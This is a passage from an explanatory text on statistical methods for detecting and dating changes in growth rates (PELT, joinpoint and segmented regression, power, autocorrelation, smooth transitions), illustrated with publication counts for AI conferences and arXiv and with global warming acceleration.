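3. Find the best division for each number of breaks. The best division of a series into three segments consists of a last segment and the best division of everything before it into two, so a computer can build the answer up step by step without trying every combination.
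4. Choose the number of breaks, either with an information criterion such as BIC or by testing one more break at a time with thresholds that allow for the search.

The method estimates the number of breaks, their dates with confidence intervals, and a regression for each segment. It can allow for autocorrelation, but only with enough data in every segment. In its usual form, the regression lines of adjacent segments need not meet at the break. Hung decided against the method because 26 yearly observations leave too few in each segment. The conference series is even shorter, so short that if each segment must cover at least three years, two breaks can be placed in only one way.

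**Joinpoint regression** is segmented regression, usually on logarithms, in which the number and dates of the knots are unknown. Epidemiologists developed it for trends in cancer rates.

1. Set the smallest and largest number of knots to consider, for example 0 and 3.
2. Fit the best model with each of these two numbers, and calculate F for the improvement.
3. Take the residuals from the simpler model, shuffle them among the years and add them back to the fitted line. This makes an artificial series for which the simpler model is true.
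4. Repeat the whole search on thousands of such series. The p-value is the fraction with an F at least as large as the real one.
5. If the p-value is low enough, raise the smaller number by one. Otherwise, lower the larger number by one. Continue until the two meet.

Each shuffled series goes through the same search, so the p-value accounts for the choice of dates. The noise need not be normal, but the residuals must be interchangeable, with equal spread and no autocorrelation. The output is a set of knots and a yearly percentage change for each segment. The US National Cancer Institute's program allows at most one knot by default for a series of seven to eleven points.

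**Binary segmentation**, the simplest method, finds the best single break and splits the series there if the break passes a threshold. It then repeats the search on each part until no part has a break that passes. It is fast, but it never reconsiders an early split, so a misplaced first break stays in the result. It may also miss two opposite changes if no single break passes the threshold at the first step. The dates it finds depend on the threshold.

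**PELT.** The name stands for "pruned exact linear time". PELT chooses the breaks that minimise

(sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of breaks),

where the cost is typically the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, and β is a penalty set by the analyst. It moves through the series one point at a time and records the best division of the data so far. To save time, it permanently discards any earlier date that can no longer be the last break in a best division. Despite this pruning, it finds the exact minimum. It returns the number and dates of the breaks for the chosen β, but no p-value. The basic version assumes a constant mean and independent noise within each segment, so an analyst should apply it to growth rates and not to a growing count, which it would cut into steps.

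A method built for counts can have the same limitation. In *Change-points analysis for generalized integer-valued autoregressive model via minimum description length principle*, Sheng and Wang (2023) model autocorrelation directly by letting each count depend on the preceding ones. But their model assumes that every segment is stationary, and so has no trend. Anyone applying it to publication counts would have to account for growth first.

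A different method, proposed by He and colleagues, separates slope changes from jumps. It smooths the series and looks for peaks in its derivatives. A jump produces a peak in the first derivative, and a slope change produces one in the second. The method then tests all the peaks together, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. The theory requires breaks to be more than eight smoothing widths apart, which is over eight years even with a width of one year. The method therefore suits long monthly or daily series better than annual counts.

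### A second knot in the conference series

A search for two knots in the conference series places them at 2019 and 2022. Growth is 50% a year up to 2019, 18% from 2019 to 2022, and 29% afterwards. The fitted curve is within 5% of every count.

This partly revises the result from the model with a knot fixed at 2022, which showed no acceleration. That model fitted one line to 2017 to 2022, so it averaged the fast early years and the slow later ones into growth of 28% a year. Growth after 2022 was no faster than that average, but it was faster than in the three years before it.

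The evidence for the second knot is suggestive at best. Its ordinary p-value is 0.016, but correcting for the search over the remaining years raises it to between 0.05 and 0.07, even if 2019 is treated as known. The model also fits six numbers, including the two dates, to only nine data points. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute a disproportionate share of the growth in 2023–2025 to NeurIPS and ACL, and the ACL counts are the doubtful ones. If the pickup is real, the conferences still grew much more slowly after it than in 2017–2019.

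### How settings decide the number of breaks

Some rule has to decide when to stop adding breaks. BIC does this by charging for each parameter. For a regression with n data points, p parameters and a sum of squared residuals S,

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + p · ln n.

Each knot adds two parameters, a slope change and a date. For the conferences, this gives:

| Model | S | Parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
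| No knot | 0.0721 | 2 | −39.0 |
| Knot at 2019 | 0.0215 | 4 | −45.5 |
| Knots at 2019 and 2022 | 0.0061 | 6 | −52.5 |

BIC selects two knots, the most in the table, but it relies on a large-sample approximation, and its penalty is too mild for nine points. AICc, a related criterion with a much steeper penalty in short series, selects no knots if the knot dates count as parameters. Sheng and Wang use a third criterion, minimum description length, which selects the model that gives the shortest coded description of the data. Its penalty also depends on the length of each segment.

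PELT's penalty, β, is also hard to choose because its size is meaningful only relative to the noise. The conferences' eight yearly growth rates on the log scale are 0.39, 0.41, 0.16, 0.21, 0.10, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.32. Their squared deviations from a single mean sum to 0.092. One break, with slower growth from 2020, lowers the sum to 0.041, and a second, with faster growth from 2023, lowers it to 0.021. PELT therefore returns no break if β is above 0.051, one if it is between 0.020 and 0.051, and two if it is between about 0.008 and 0.020.

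A common rule sets the penalty β to 2σ² · ln n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. But the estimate of σ² depends on how many breaks the analyst assumes. In this series, PELT finds as many breaks as the analyst assumed, whether zero, one or two. If the analyst assumes none, every departure from the overall mean counts as noise, β is 0.055 and PELT finds no break. Assuming one break gives β = 0.028 and one break. Assuming two gives β = 0.017 and two breaks.

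Search methods can disagree widely on the same data. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, tracked the monthly shares of 17 themes in about 250,000 AI-related posts and comments from education forums on Reddit, from November 2022 to April 2026. PELT found no break at any penalty they tried, from 5 to 50. They also used binary segmentation and an exact search, which both return a number of breaks chosen in advance. When set to find one break, these methods returned July 2024. When set to find two, they added September 2023, and so on, up to five breaks. The researchers adopted two breaks and divided the discussion into three phases. They dropped the next candidate, December 2024, because they saw it as a passing spike in one theme.

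Methods set to find k breaks return k breaks even from pure noise, so their output cannot show that the phases exist. The researchers take PELT's result as a sign that the discussion drifted gradually, but the penalties may simply have been too high. If they entered the shares as fractions and used squared deviations as the cost, a theme that moved by 10 percentage points in one month added only 0.01 to the sum of squares. A break could justify a penalty of 5 only if that sum averaged at least 0.12 a month over the 42 months, far more than the reported shares suggest. In that case, PELT could not have found a break. A lower penalty would have produced the same kind of dates as the other methods.

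The choice of years used to fit a trend also affects the result, even when the analyst is not searching for a break date. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) measures how far the 40,458 papers under review for the 2027 ICLR conference exceed the earlier trend. A trend fitted to 2023–2025 grows 54% a year and predicts 26,400 papers, which leaves an excess of 14,000. Fitting the trend to other years gives an excess of between 11,600 and 21,800. The excess is large in every case, so the existence of a jump is much more certain than its size.

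### Matching breaks to history

Once a search has returned break dates, researchers may look for events that explain them. The best-known example in the study of science is Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), again titled *Growth rates of modern science*, which follows publications from the seventeenth century to 2018. They combined four databases (Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science) in one model and estimated the missing early years. A single exponential gives growth of 4.10% a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years. They then fitted segmented regressions with unknown break dates, chose among them by BIC, and reported that five segments fitted best.

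The BIC values hardly support that choice. They are −549.85 for four segments and −549.89 for five, a difference far too small to prefer either. The paper's own list of historical phases has only four, with a gap between 1809 and 1815:

| Period | Growth per year | Interpretation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | Emergence of modern physics, before industrialisation |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | Industrial Revolution |
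| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | Economic crises, world wars and their aftermath |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | Post-war period |

The evidence that growth varied at all is much stronger. BIC falls from about 2,019 for one segment to 67 for two and −360 for three. These differences are probably exaggerated because the researchers modelled the cumulative number of publications, which changes slowly and leaves strongly autocorrelated residuals. They set the autocorrelation aside because the model explains over 99% of the variance, but almost any rising curve explains that much of the variance in a cumulative total. Ignoring the autocorrelation makes BIC overstate how much independent information each year adds.

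Cumulative totals also make breaks harder to date. If yearly output had long grown at 3% a year and then switched to 6%, the cumulative total would be growing at only about 3.9% ten years later and 4.6% after twenty. A knot in the cumulative series can therefore fall well after the change in yearly output.

The search may have failed in some cases. For the life sciences, BIC rises from −316 with four segments to 1,478 with five. A five-segment model can always reproduce the best four-segment fit, so its BIC should be higher by at most the penalty for three extra parameters. A rise of nearly 1,800 suggests that the program stopped at a poor solution.

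The researchers write that the segments "can be interpreted very well" in terms of economic and political developments. But they chose these interpretations after seeing the dates, and in three and a half centuries there are enough wars, depressions and inventions that any year is close to an important event. The matches are also loose. The third phase starts in 1881, eight years after the long depression began and 33 years before the First World War, and the post-war phase starts seven years after the Second World War ended.

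An earlier study by two of the same researchers shows how flexible such matching can be. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) found a break around 1750 in the yearly number of cited references and linked it to the start of the Industrial Revolution, whereas the 2021 study begins its Industrial Revolution phase in 1815. The earlier study chose its number of segments by looking at the curve and stopping when extra segments no longer explained much more variance. Its last segment, a decline, was an artifact of the database, because other papers had not yet had time to cite the newest publications.

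The Second World War is a better match. For the physical and technical sciences, the 2021 study found a segment from 1936 to 1943 in which publications declined, and earlier studies with other data had found the same dip. Anyone could have predicted its approximate date and direction without seeing the curve, whereas the Industrial Revolution has no comparably sharp date to test.

However, war does not explain the fastest growth in the study. Output in the physical and technical sciences grew 22.78% a year between 1793 and 1810, when Europe was at war for most of that period. Bornmann and colleagues single out this jump as one they cannot explain, and they leave the causes of the different growth rates to future research.

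## What a short and noisy series can detect

A series of nine or ten yearly counts can reveal a large change in growth but will often miss a moderate one. The smallest change it can reveal depends on how far the counts scatter around their trend, how many years the series covers, and where the knot falls.

### Why large counts still scatter

If the conference counts had only Poisson variation, the slope change at 2022 would have a standard error of about 0.006, and a test would usually detect a rise in growth from 28% to 30% a year. The real scatter is about 11%, and most of it comes from influences shared by many papers, so counting more papers per year adds little power. Adding more years of data or removing some of the noise would help.

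Counts for single venues are noisier still. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) lists 571 papers for the language conference ACL in 2020, then 577, 603, 911 and 864 in the next four years. The count grew by 1%, 5% and 51%, then fell by 5%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of ACL's counts for 2014–2024 has a typical residual of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a line fitted to the five-conference totals.

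Overdispersion is hard to measure in a short series. In the security bulletins that De Gregorio studied, the estimate of α, the extra variation, was practically zero, but its 95% upper bound was 0.15. An α of that size would add noise of about 39% (√0.15) to each yearly count, about as much as Poisson noise does at seven bulletins a year.

### The standard error of a slope change

For the conference series, the standard error of c was 0.548 times the typical residual, or 0.059. The factor 0.548 follows from three steps.

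1. Take the term max(0, t − k) and fit a straight line to it over all the years. That line is indistinguishable from ordinary steady growth, so only the remainder, r(t), carries information about a slope change. With a knot at 2022, the nine values of r are 0.67, 0.33, 0, −0.33, −0.67, −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1.
2. The estimate of c is the sum of r(t) · ln N(t) over all years, divided by the sum of r(t)², which is 3.33 here.
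3. If the noise is independent from year to year with standard deviation σ, the standard error of c is σ / √3.33, or 0.548σ.

A close approximation for any series of n years is

standard error of c ≈ 1.73 · σ · [n / (A · B)]^(3/2),

where A and B are the numbers of years before and after the knot, with half of the knot's own year on each side. If the series becomes twice as long and the knot keeps its relative position, the standard error falls by a factor of 2.8. It rises steeply as the knot approaches either end.

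With six degrees of freedom, a 95% interval extends 2.45 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the conferences, the interval for the change in annual log growth runs from −0.17 to +0.12. If growth before 2022 was 28% a year, growth afterwards could have been anywhere from about 8% to 44% a year.

A true change equal to the significance threshold of 2.45 standard errors would produce a significant result only about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detection (80% power), the change must be about 3.4 standard errors. The table applies this to the conference series, assuming the same scatter and 28% growth before the knot.

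| Knot | Years after the knot | Standard error of c | Growth needed afterwards for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 0.055 | 54% |
| 2022 | 3 | 0.059 | 57% |
| 2023 | 2 | 0.077 | 66% |
| 2024 | 1 | 0.137 | 104% |

An acceleration as large as the OECD's, from 10% to 23% a year, would be statistically significant in a series like this only about a third of the time. Five more years of data, to 2030, would lower the growth needed for detection after a 2022 knot from 57% to 41%.

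Even a large jump can be statistically insignificant if the series before it is short. The 40,458 papers counted in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* exceed the 2023–2026 trend by 40%, while the four earlier counts lie within about 5% of it. The jump's t-statistic is 4.1, which is still not significant at the 5% level because a line fitted to four points leaves only two degrees of freedom, raising the threshold from about 2 to 4.3.

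### Shocks and incomplete years

The second step also shows how much a single odd year can change the estimate of c. In the conference series, the logarithm of the 2025 count has a weight of 0.3 in that estimate, and the logarithm of the 2022 count has a weight of −0.3. If the 2025 count were missing a tenth of its papers, the estimate would fall from −0.028 to −0.060. The same shortfall in 2022 would raise it to about zero.

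Databases often have such a shortfall in the latest year because they take time to index papers. With monthly data the analyst can drop the last month. Contaldi left out October 2026, for which arXiv had recorded 31,672 submissions by the 23rd. Treating October as a full month would have shown a 22% fall from September.

Low counts near the knot make growth appear to accelerate. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which uses OpenAlex, reports that the number of AI papers dipped in 2012 because some conferences did not take place that year. It also reports faster growth after 2015, and a test for that change would have to keep the 2012 dip from exaggerating the acceleration.

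The pandemic is harder to deal with because it affected several years, in both directions. Contaldi added two knots, at April 2020 and April 2021, to absorb a surge in submissions and the correction that followed. Even with monthly data, Contaldi could not separate a break in mid-2022 from the recovery after that correction. Annual data have one point per year, far too few to estimate separate knots at 2020, 2021 and 2022.

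### Autocorrelation

The formula for the standard error assumes that each year's deviation from trend is independent of the previous year's. But a popular topic or a generous budget can raise output for several years in a row, and a run of high years at the end of a series looks like faster growth. The fitted line also shifts towards such runs, which makes the residuals too small. If successive deviations in the conference series had a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error would be about 1.5 times the reported one, and a test at the 5% level would give a false alarm roughly 15% of the time.

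Regressions on short series also hide autocorrelation. With nine points and three fitted parameters, independent noise produces residuals whose year-to-year correlation averages about −0.34, because fitting makes them change sign often. The correlation in the conference residuals is 0.14, which is small but well above the average for independent noise.

Newey–West standard errors are a common remedy for autocorrelation. They add the products of residuals from neighbouring periods to the usual calculation, so that persistent deviations enlarge the standard error. The method needs a long series. For the conferences, with a lag of one year, it gives a standard error of 0.044, smaller than the ordinary 0.059 even though the autocorrelation is positive. A small-sample adjustment that some programs apply raises it only to 0.054. The method uses the fitted residuals, which tend to be smaller than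 the true deviations, and nine residuals are too few to estimate persistence well.

Longer series reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) used Newey–West standard errors on 672 months of temperature data. In simulations with realistic noise, the t-statistic had to exceed 2.5 or 2.6 for significance at the 5% level, rather than the standard 1.96.

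Another remedy replaces the number of observations with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between successive residuals. Contaldi's monthly residuals have ρ = 0.21, so 201 months of data count as about 131. One additional knot after the pandemic lowers BIC by 83 with the full sample size and by 52 with the effective one, still strong evidence. For nine years with ρ = 0.5, however, the formula gives three observations, as many as the model has parameters. At that length an analyst can do little more than assume several plausible values of ρ and see whether the verdict changes.

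### Why "no significant break" is not "no break"

A non-significant result means that steady growth could have produced the data, but so could many kinds of unsteady growth, as the wide interval for the conferences shows. An analyst needs a different test to conclude that growth did not change much.

In an equivalence test, the analyst sets a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out larger changes. The usual version requires the 90% interval to lie between minus and plus the margin. For the conferences, this interval runs from −0.14 to +0.09. With a margin of 0.112, the size of the OECD's acceleration, the series fails the test because the interval includes slowdowns larger than that.

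A non-inferiority test checks only one direction. An analyst concerned only with acceleration would compare the upper end of the interval, +0.09, with the margin, and the series would pass. If the noise is independent, growth after 2022 was probably no higher than about 40% a year. If autocorrelation made the true standard error 1.5 times as large, the upper end would rise to 0.14 and the series would fail this test too.

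### Eleven points from 2.5 million papers

Bekkerman and colleagues collected the full text of about 2.5 million papers, far more than most studies use, but the papers cover only eleven years, from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, and those in the health and life sciences came from the biomedical archive PubMed Central. For each discipline they calculated yearly averages, such as paper length or number of references, and fitted a segmented regression with a knot at 2022. Each regression fits three parameters to eleven points, which leaves eight degrees of freedom, and only three of the points come after the knot.

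Because they tested five disciplines on each measure, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests to give 1%. This limits false alarms but reduces statistical power. A slope change must now be 4.3 standard errors, instead of 3.2, to have an 80% chance of detection.

Their result for lexical diversity, the variety of words in a paper, shows how large a change can go undetected. In computer science it rose by 0.0039 a year before the knot and 0.0063 after it, a 64% increase in slope. The p-value is 0.25, and the 99% interval includes both no further rise and a slope more than three times as steep as before. In mathematics and physics the p-values were 0.012 and 0.013, just above the threshold. The researchers correctly report no significant change in any discipline, but in computer science these data could hardly have revealed anything less than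 a drastic change.

They did find changes on other measures. Of 45 tests across nine measures of text, topics and structure, 15 passed the 1% threshold. Chance alone would produce fewer than one if the noise model is right. They describe several of these changes as slight and attribute others to the pandemic or to standard article formats. Their conclusion that language models have not yet transformed science therefore depends on the tests and on their judgements about how large the changes are and what caused them.

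They examined topic diversity most closely, measuring it as the average distance between the scientific terms of two randomly chosen papers, from 0 for identical use of terms to 1 for no overlap. To test whether diversity fell faster after 2022, they estimated the gap in 2025 between the fitted line and the old trend. They then reported the smallest non-inferiority margin that each discipline passed.

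They also calculated a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if the slope did not change divided by the probability of the data if the decline became faster. Values above 3 favour an unchanged slope, and values below 1/3 favour a faster decline.

| Discipline | Gap in 2025 | Smallest margin passed | Bayes factor | Margin without 2025 | Bayes factor without 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
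| Computer science | +0.0022 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.0008 | 2.4 |
| Mathematics | +0.0012 | 0 | 5.2 | 0.0006 | 3.5 |
| Physics | +0.0005 | 0.0006 | 5.3 | 0.0014 | 1.4 |
| Health sciences | −0.0014 | 0.0030 | 0.14 | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
| Life sciences | −0.0011 | 0.0044 | 0.72 | 0.0045 | 1.3 |

Computer science and mathematics pass even with a margin of zero, which is good evidence that diversity in those fields did not fall faster than the old trend. The life sciences could have lost up to 0.0044 more than that trend implied, which is more than a quarter of computer science's total decline over the decade (0.016). Whether that is negligible depends on the margin, which the researchers did not commit to.

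The Bayes factors depend on how large a decline the analyst considers plausible beforehand. For computer science, the factor is 1.9 if the prior assumes small declines and 14 if it allows large ones, because a large decline fits the data much worse than a small one. The Bayes factor also compares only two possibilities, no change and a faster decline. It therefore favours "no change" in computer science even though the ordinary test found a significant slope change (p = 0.009), because that change was towards a slower decline.

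Much of this depends on 2025. Without that year, the evidence for a faster decline in the health sciences disappears, the slope change in physics changes sign, and computer science and mathematics no longer pass at a margin of zero. Dropping the year inevitably reduces precision, because having two later points instead of three raises the standard error by 44% even if the scatter stays the same. The researchers therefore warn against reading the health result as a lasting change.

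The researchers ran placebo tests for breaks in the years 2017 to 2021. None of the 25 tests was significant at the 1% level, and the smallest p-value was 0.019. This is only mildly reassuring, because 25 tests should produce just 0.25 false alarms on average at that level. The placebo regressions also included the years after 2022, so a real break in 2022 could have affected them. A cleaner test would use only data from before the event. The health sciences did show a significant change at a knot of 2023, which the researchers attribute to the time biomedical papers take to appear.

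The problem recurred when the researchers used Newey–West errors to correct for autocorrelation. For vocabulary size in computer science, the residuals had a correlation of 0.51, and the correction lowered the p-value from 0.002 to below 0.0001. The drop probably occurred because eleven points are too few for the method, though the researchers treat it as confirmation.

### Why millions of observations did not help

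Bekkerman and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data. They had 5.5 million distances between pairs of papers, 100,000 for each discipline and year. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled the pairs within every year, recalculated the yearly averages and refitted the regression. Every discipline showed a slope change with p below 0.0002, and every discipline still did when they moved the knot to a placebo date such as 2019.

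The reason is that a yearly average can deviate from trend in two ways:

variance of a yearly average = (variance between pairs) / (number of pairs) + variance between years.

With 100,000 pairs, the first term is tiny, and the sampling error of a yearly average is well below 0.0001. The second term reflects differences between one year's papers and the next year's, and adding pairs does not reduce it. The averages scatter around a straight line by 0.0003 to 0.0008. Resampling within years keeps these yearly deviations and treats them as part of the trend, so the bootstrap in effect tests whether the averages lie on a perfectly straight line. Any knot gives a tiny p-value because no real series is perfectly straight.

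The researchers recognise that the sample size produced these results and rely on the regressions with eleven points. Resampling individual papers to test a publication count would be the same mistake as using a plain Poisson regression.

Their tests of the number of papers, which bear most directly on whether there was a take-off, use raw counts. Computer science papers from Asia, for example, increased by 1,030 a year before the knot and 4,536 a year after it (p = 0.00003), but steady percentage growth can also produce such a break. In the health and life sciences, they themselves reject an apparent take-off in 2023 because it probably reflects a low count in 2022, after the pandemic disrupted research.

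### The warming surge

Climate scientists have similarly argued over whether global warming has accelerated since the 1970s. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) calculated how large an acceleration must be for a test to detect it. In one of the main temperature records, the strongest candidate for a break after 1970 was 2012. Warming rose from 0.019°C a year up to then to 0.029°C a year afterwards, a 53% increase with a t-statistic of 1.5.

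If the date had been fixed in advance, a t statistic above 2.0 would have been significant. Because the date was chosen by searching, the study simulated 100,000 series with steady warming and the same autocorrelation, which gave a threshold of 3.1. The estimated warming rate after 2012 would have had to be 107% higher than before to reach that threshold. Since this is the smallest estimate that would count as significant, a true increase of that size would go undetected about half the time.

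They repeated the calculation for other dates. With data up to 2024, a surge that began in 2010 would need to be at least 84% to be detectable, and one that began in 2015 at least 133%. With data up to 2040, the threshold for a surge that began in 2010 would fall to 39%. When they ignored autocorrelation, their method found several breaks after 1970 that they consider spurious. They also stressed that a real change might be too small or too recent to detect.

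Other measurements had less noise. In October 2024, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed to satellite and ocean data that already showed the Earth heating up faster. Foster and Rahmstorf (*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, March 2026) applied the same type of break test to the surface temperatures. Adding 2024 to the raw data did not make the acceleration significant. They then estimated and subtracted the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation. In all five records they examined, the adjusted data showed a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence.

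Live Science's *'The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014'* reports that warming rose from just under 0.2°C to about 0.35°C per decade. This increase of roughly 80% was too small to detect in the raw data but could be detected once much of the noise was removed. Even then, only two of the five records reached 95% confidence when the last two years, 2023 and 2024, were left out.

Removing noise introduces uncertainty. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests treat the temperature adjustment as exact. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, raised the same objection in comments to Live Science and maintained that there was no statistical evidence of a surge.

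Vera-Valdés partly met this objection by estimating the trend and the effects of El Niño and the sun in a single regression, so that the uncertainty in the trend includes the uncertainty in those effects. With data up to 2025, the acceleration was significant in all five records. Vera-Valdés also repeated the test as each new month of data arrived, correcting for the 432 repetitions. By this stricter standard, acceleration became detectable in three records between mid-2023 and mid-2024 and was not yet detectable in the other two.

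Analysts can adjust publication counts in a similar way when the cause of the noise is on record. For example, Contaldi's weekday term implies that a month with 23 weekdays brings about 13% more submissions than one with 20, and including the term lowers BIC by 65. An analyst could also correct annual conference totals for which meetings took place each year, using the conferences' calendars rather than inferring the meetings from dips in the counts.

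## Telling an abrupt change from gradual acceleration

A test can establish that growth changed without establishing how quickly. People who find a break in a publication count nevertheless often describe the change as sudden. Their reasoning usually runs like this:

1. If the growth rate had stayed constant, the test would rarely have given such an extreme result.
2. The test did give such a result.
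3. So the growth rate probably changed.
4. When a growth rate changes, it changes suddenly, at a particular date.
5. So the growth rate changed suddenly, at about the date of the best-fitting knot.

Steps 1 to 3 hold if the noise model is right. Step 4 is false, because a break test also responds to a growth rate that rises a little every year. If the growth rate rises steadily through a long series, a single knot in the middle accounts for 94% (15/16) of the series' departure from a straight line on a log scale. Segmented regression therefore rejects constant growth almost as readily when the growth rate rises steadily as when it changes at a single date.

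Break tests respond to gradual change as well as abrupt change. *Testing for change in mean of heteroskedastic time series* (2011) examines the same test against a sudden jump and a smooth transition, and calls the smooth case more realistic. Gradual change can also lead a search to find too many breaks. *Estimating Time-Varying Parameters of Various Smoothness in Linear Models via Kernel Regression* (2024) describes simulations that combined gradual drift with two real breaks. A sequential search found more than two breaks in 26% of the series with 100 observations, and it overcounted more often in longer series.

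Published analyses often leave out the comparison required in step 4. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowMe Paper Radar*, fitted trends to arXiv's monthly counts of computer science papers since 2010. A model with a jump and a slope change at January 2023 has a BIC of −221.7, compared with −211.4 for a single trend. This counts against constant growth, but they report no BIC for a smoothly accelerating trend. The 2021 study *Growth rates of modern science* also omits this comparison. It compares models of up to five segments with a single exponential and a single logistic curve, but not with a model whose growth rate changes gradually.

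### Smooth alternatives to a knot

The simplest smooth alternative adds a squared term to the logarithm of the count:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + q·t².

The growth rate is then b + 2q·t, which changes by 2q every year. The model has no break date and only one more parameter than constant growth.

Hyperbolic growth accelerates faster. In its simplest form,

N(t) = M / (T − t),

where M sets the scale and T is a date in the future. The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so it is 0.1 ten years before T and 0.2 five years before. This happens when the growth rate is proportional to the size already reached, for example if every new paper made all researchers slightly more productive. Because the formula gives an infinite count at T, it can describe a real series only for a while.

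A logistic curve can replace a knot only where the growth rate falls, because the curve's own growth rate, g·(1 − N/K) with K as the ceiling, falls from the start. If the growth rate of AI papers rose, a single logistic curve cannot explain the rise.

Smooth transition regression keeps the old and new growth rates of a knot model and estimates how long the change between them took. One version lets the growth rate follow an S-curve:

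growth rate = b + c / (1 + e^(−(t − τ)/γ)), and so ln N(t) = a + b·t + c·γ·ln(1 + e^((t − τ)/γ)).

Here τ is the midpoint of the change and γ sets its duration. The growth rate completes the middle 80% of its change in about 4.4γ years. As γ approaches zero, the curve becomes a line with a knot at τ, so the abrupt change is a special case of the gradual one.

Ferreira and Zocchi (2020), in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*, review many versions of this idea. An early one, by Bacon and Watts, blends the two straight lines themselves rather than their slopes. The blended curve has to pass through the corner where the lines meet, which creates an artificial bulge. For a publication count that speeds up, the curve would dip below the old trend just before the change, as if growth had slowed first. The bent cable, a model by Chiu and colleagues, avoids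 this by rounding off the corner. With x = t − k, it replaces the term max(0, x) of a segmented regression by

(x + ζ)² / (4ζ) for x between −ζ and ζ,

and leaves the straight lines outside that range unchanged. The growth rate then changes evenly over 2ζ years.

The table compares models of the slowdown in the five-conference series: a sudden bend at 2019, bent cables with two different widths, and a quadratic.

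| Form of the slowdown | Growth in 2017 | Growth in 2025 | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, at 2019 | 45% | 23.5% | 0.0215 |
| Over two years, mid-2017 to mid-2019 | 53% | 24% | 0.0234 |
| Over four years, 2016 to 2020 | 54% | 23% | 0.0262 |
| Steady throughout (quadratic) | 35% | 20% | 0.0552 |

The sudden bend fits best, but it beats the four-year change by less than 2 points of BIC. When Contaldi dated breaks in arXiv data, he treated differences that small as within the margin of uncertainty. The conference data therefore do not show whether growth dropped suddenly or declined over four years. They are evidence against a slowdown that continued at the same pace until 2025, because the quadratic's BIC is about 6 points higher than the sudden bend's.

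Analysts can also estimate the duration instead of trying a few values, but the estimate is often poor. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) simulates nearly instantaneous changes with a true speed parameter of 3.0. The estimates of that parameter were too low by about 1.9 on average, because hardly any observations fell inside the transition. The estimates of the size of the change were much more accurate.

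Good data can show whether a change was abrupt or gradual. *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression* (2010) uses measurements of core body temperature during blood loss. In one case, the bent cable clearly fits better than a sharp corner. In another, the estimated width of the bend is zero, so the two fits are identical. Even then, a claim of suddenness needs an upper limit on the width, because an estimate of zero means little if its confidence interval extends to five years.

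### A total can accelerate when none of its parts does

Suppose that one group of fields publishes 10,000 papers a year and grows 8% a year, while another publishes 4,000 and grows 24%. These rates are close to those that Contaldi measured on arXiv outside and inside computer science. Neither group ever changes its growth rate, but their total accelerates:

| Year | Slower group | Faster group | Faster group's share | Growth of the total |
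|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 29% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14,693 | 11,727 | 44% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 21,589 | 34,378 | 61% | 17.8% |

The growth rate of a total is the average of its parts' growth rates, weighted by their size. The faster group's share keeps rising, so the average moves towards that group's 24%. On a log scale, the total's growth rate rises by p·(1 − p)·D² a year, where p is the faster group's share and D is the difference between the two growth rates. A sum of fields growing steadily at different rates therefore always accelerates, and with two groups it accelerates fastest when they are equal in size.

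A segmented regression with a knot at year 5 fits this total to within about 1%, with growth rising from about 13.5% to 16% at the knot. With ten years of monthly data and noise like that on arXiv, the slope change would be about three standard errors, which is usually enough to reject constant growth. The rejection would be correct, since the total's growth did change, but there was no event in year 5 for an analyst to find.

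If separate tests show that each part of the total has a constant growth rate, the mixture of different rates explains the total's acceleration. This works only to the extent that each part is uniform. Computer science, for example, is itself a mixture of faster- and slower-growing subjects, so its output can accelerate for the same reason.

### How close the smooth and kinked curves are

Suppose that growth rises evenly from b to b + c over w years, centred on a knot at k. This is a bent cable with ζ = w/2. It coincides with the kinked line before and after those w years and lies above it in between. The gap is largest at the knot, where the formula gives c·ζ/4, or

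largest gap = c·w/8.

If growth rises from 9% to 16% a year, c is 0.062. Over four years, the largest gap is 0.062 × 4/8 = 0.031, or about 3%, and one year before or after the knot it is below 1%. The conference counts scatter around their trend by about 11%, so annual data like these could not reveal a gap this small.

A longer series helps much less in telling an abrupt change from a gradual one than in detecting that growth changed. More years before and after the change improve the estimates of the old and new growth rates, but only the years during the transition help show how long it took. Even if both growth rates were known exactly, a rise from 9% to 16% would have to take about 19 years for a test on annual counts with 10% scatter to have 80% power to distinguish it from a sudden change.

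Monthly data provide more points during the transition. With the scatter and autocorrelation in Contaldi's monthly data, the same rise would have to take about six years to be distinguishable from an abrupt change. That figure is optimistic because it assumes all the noise is monthly. From 1997 to 2022, arXiv's annual growth had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about twice what monthly noise would produce. Some influences on growth therefore last a year or more, and using monthly data does not average them out.

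Monthly counts are most useful when a change is large and fast. They also let the analyst estimate the noise from many residuals instead of a few, and date a change more precisely. Contaldi, for example, narrowed the date of a break in mathematics on arXiv to March or April 2026.

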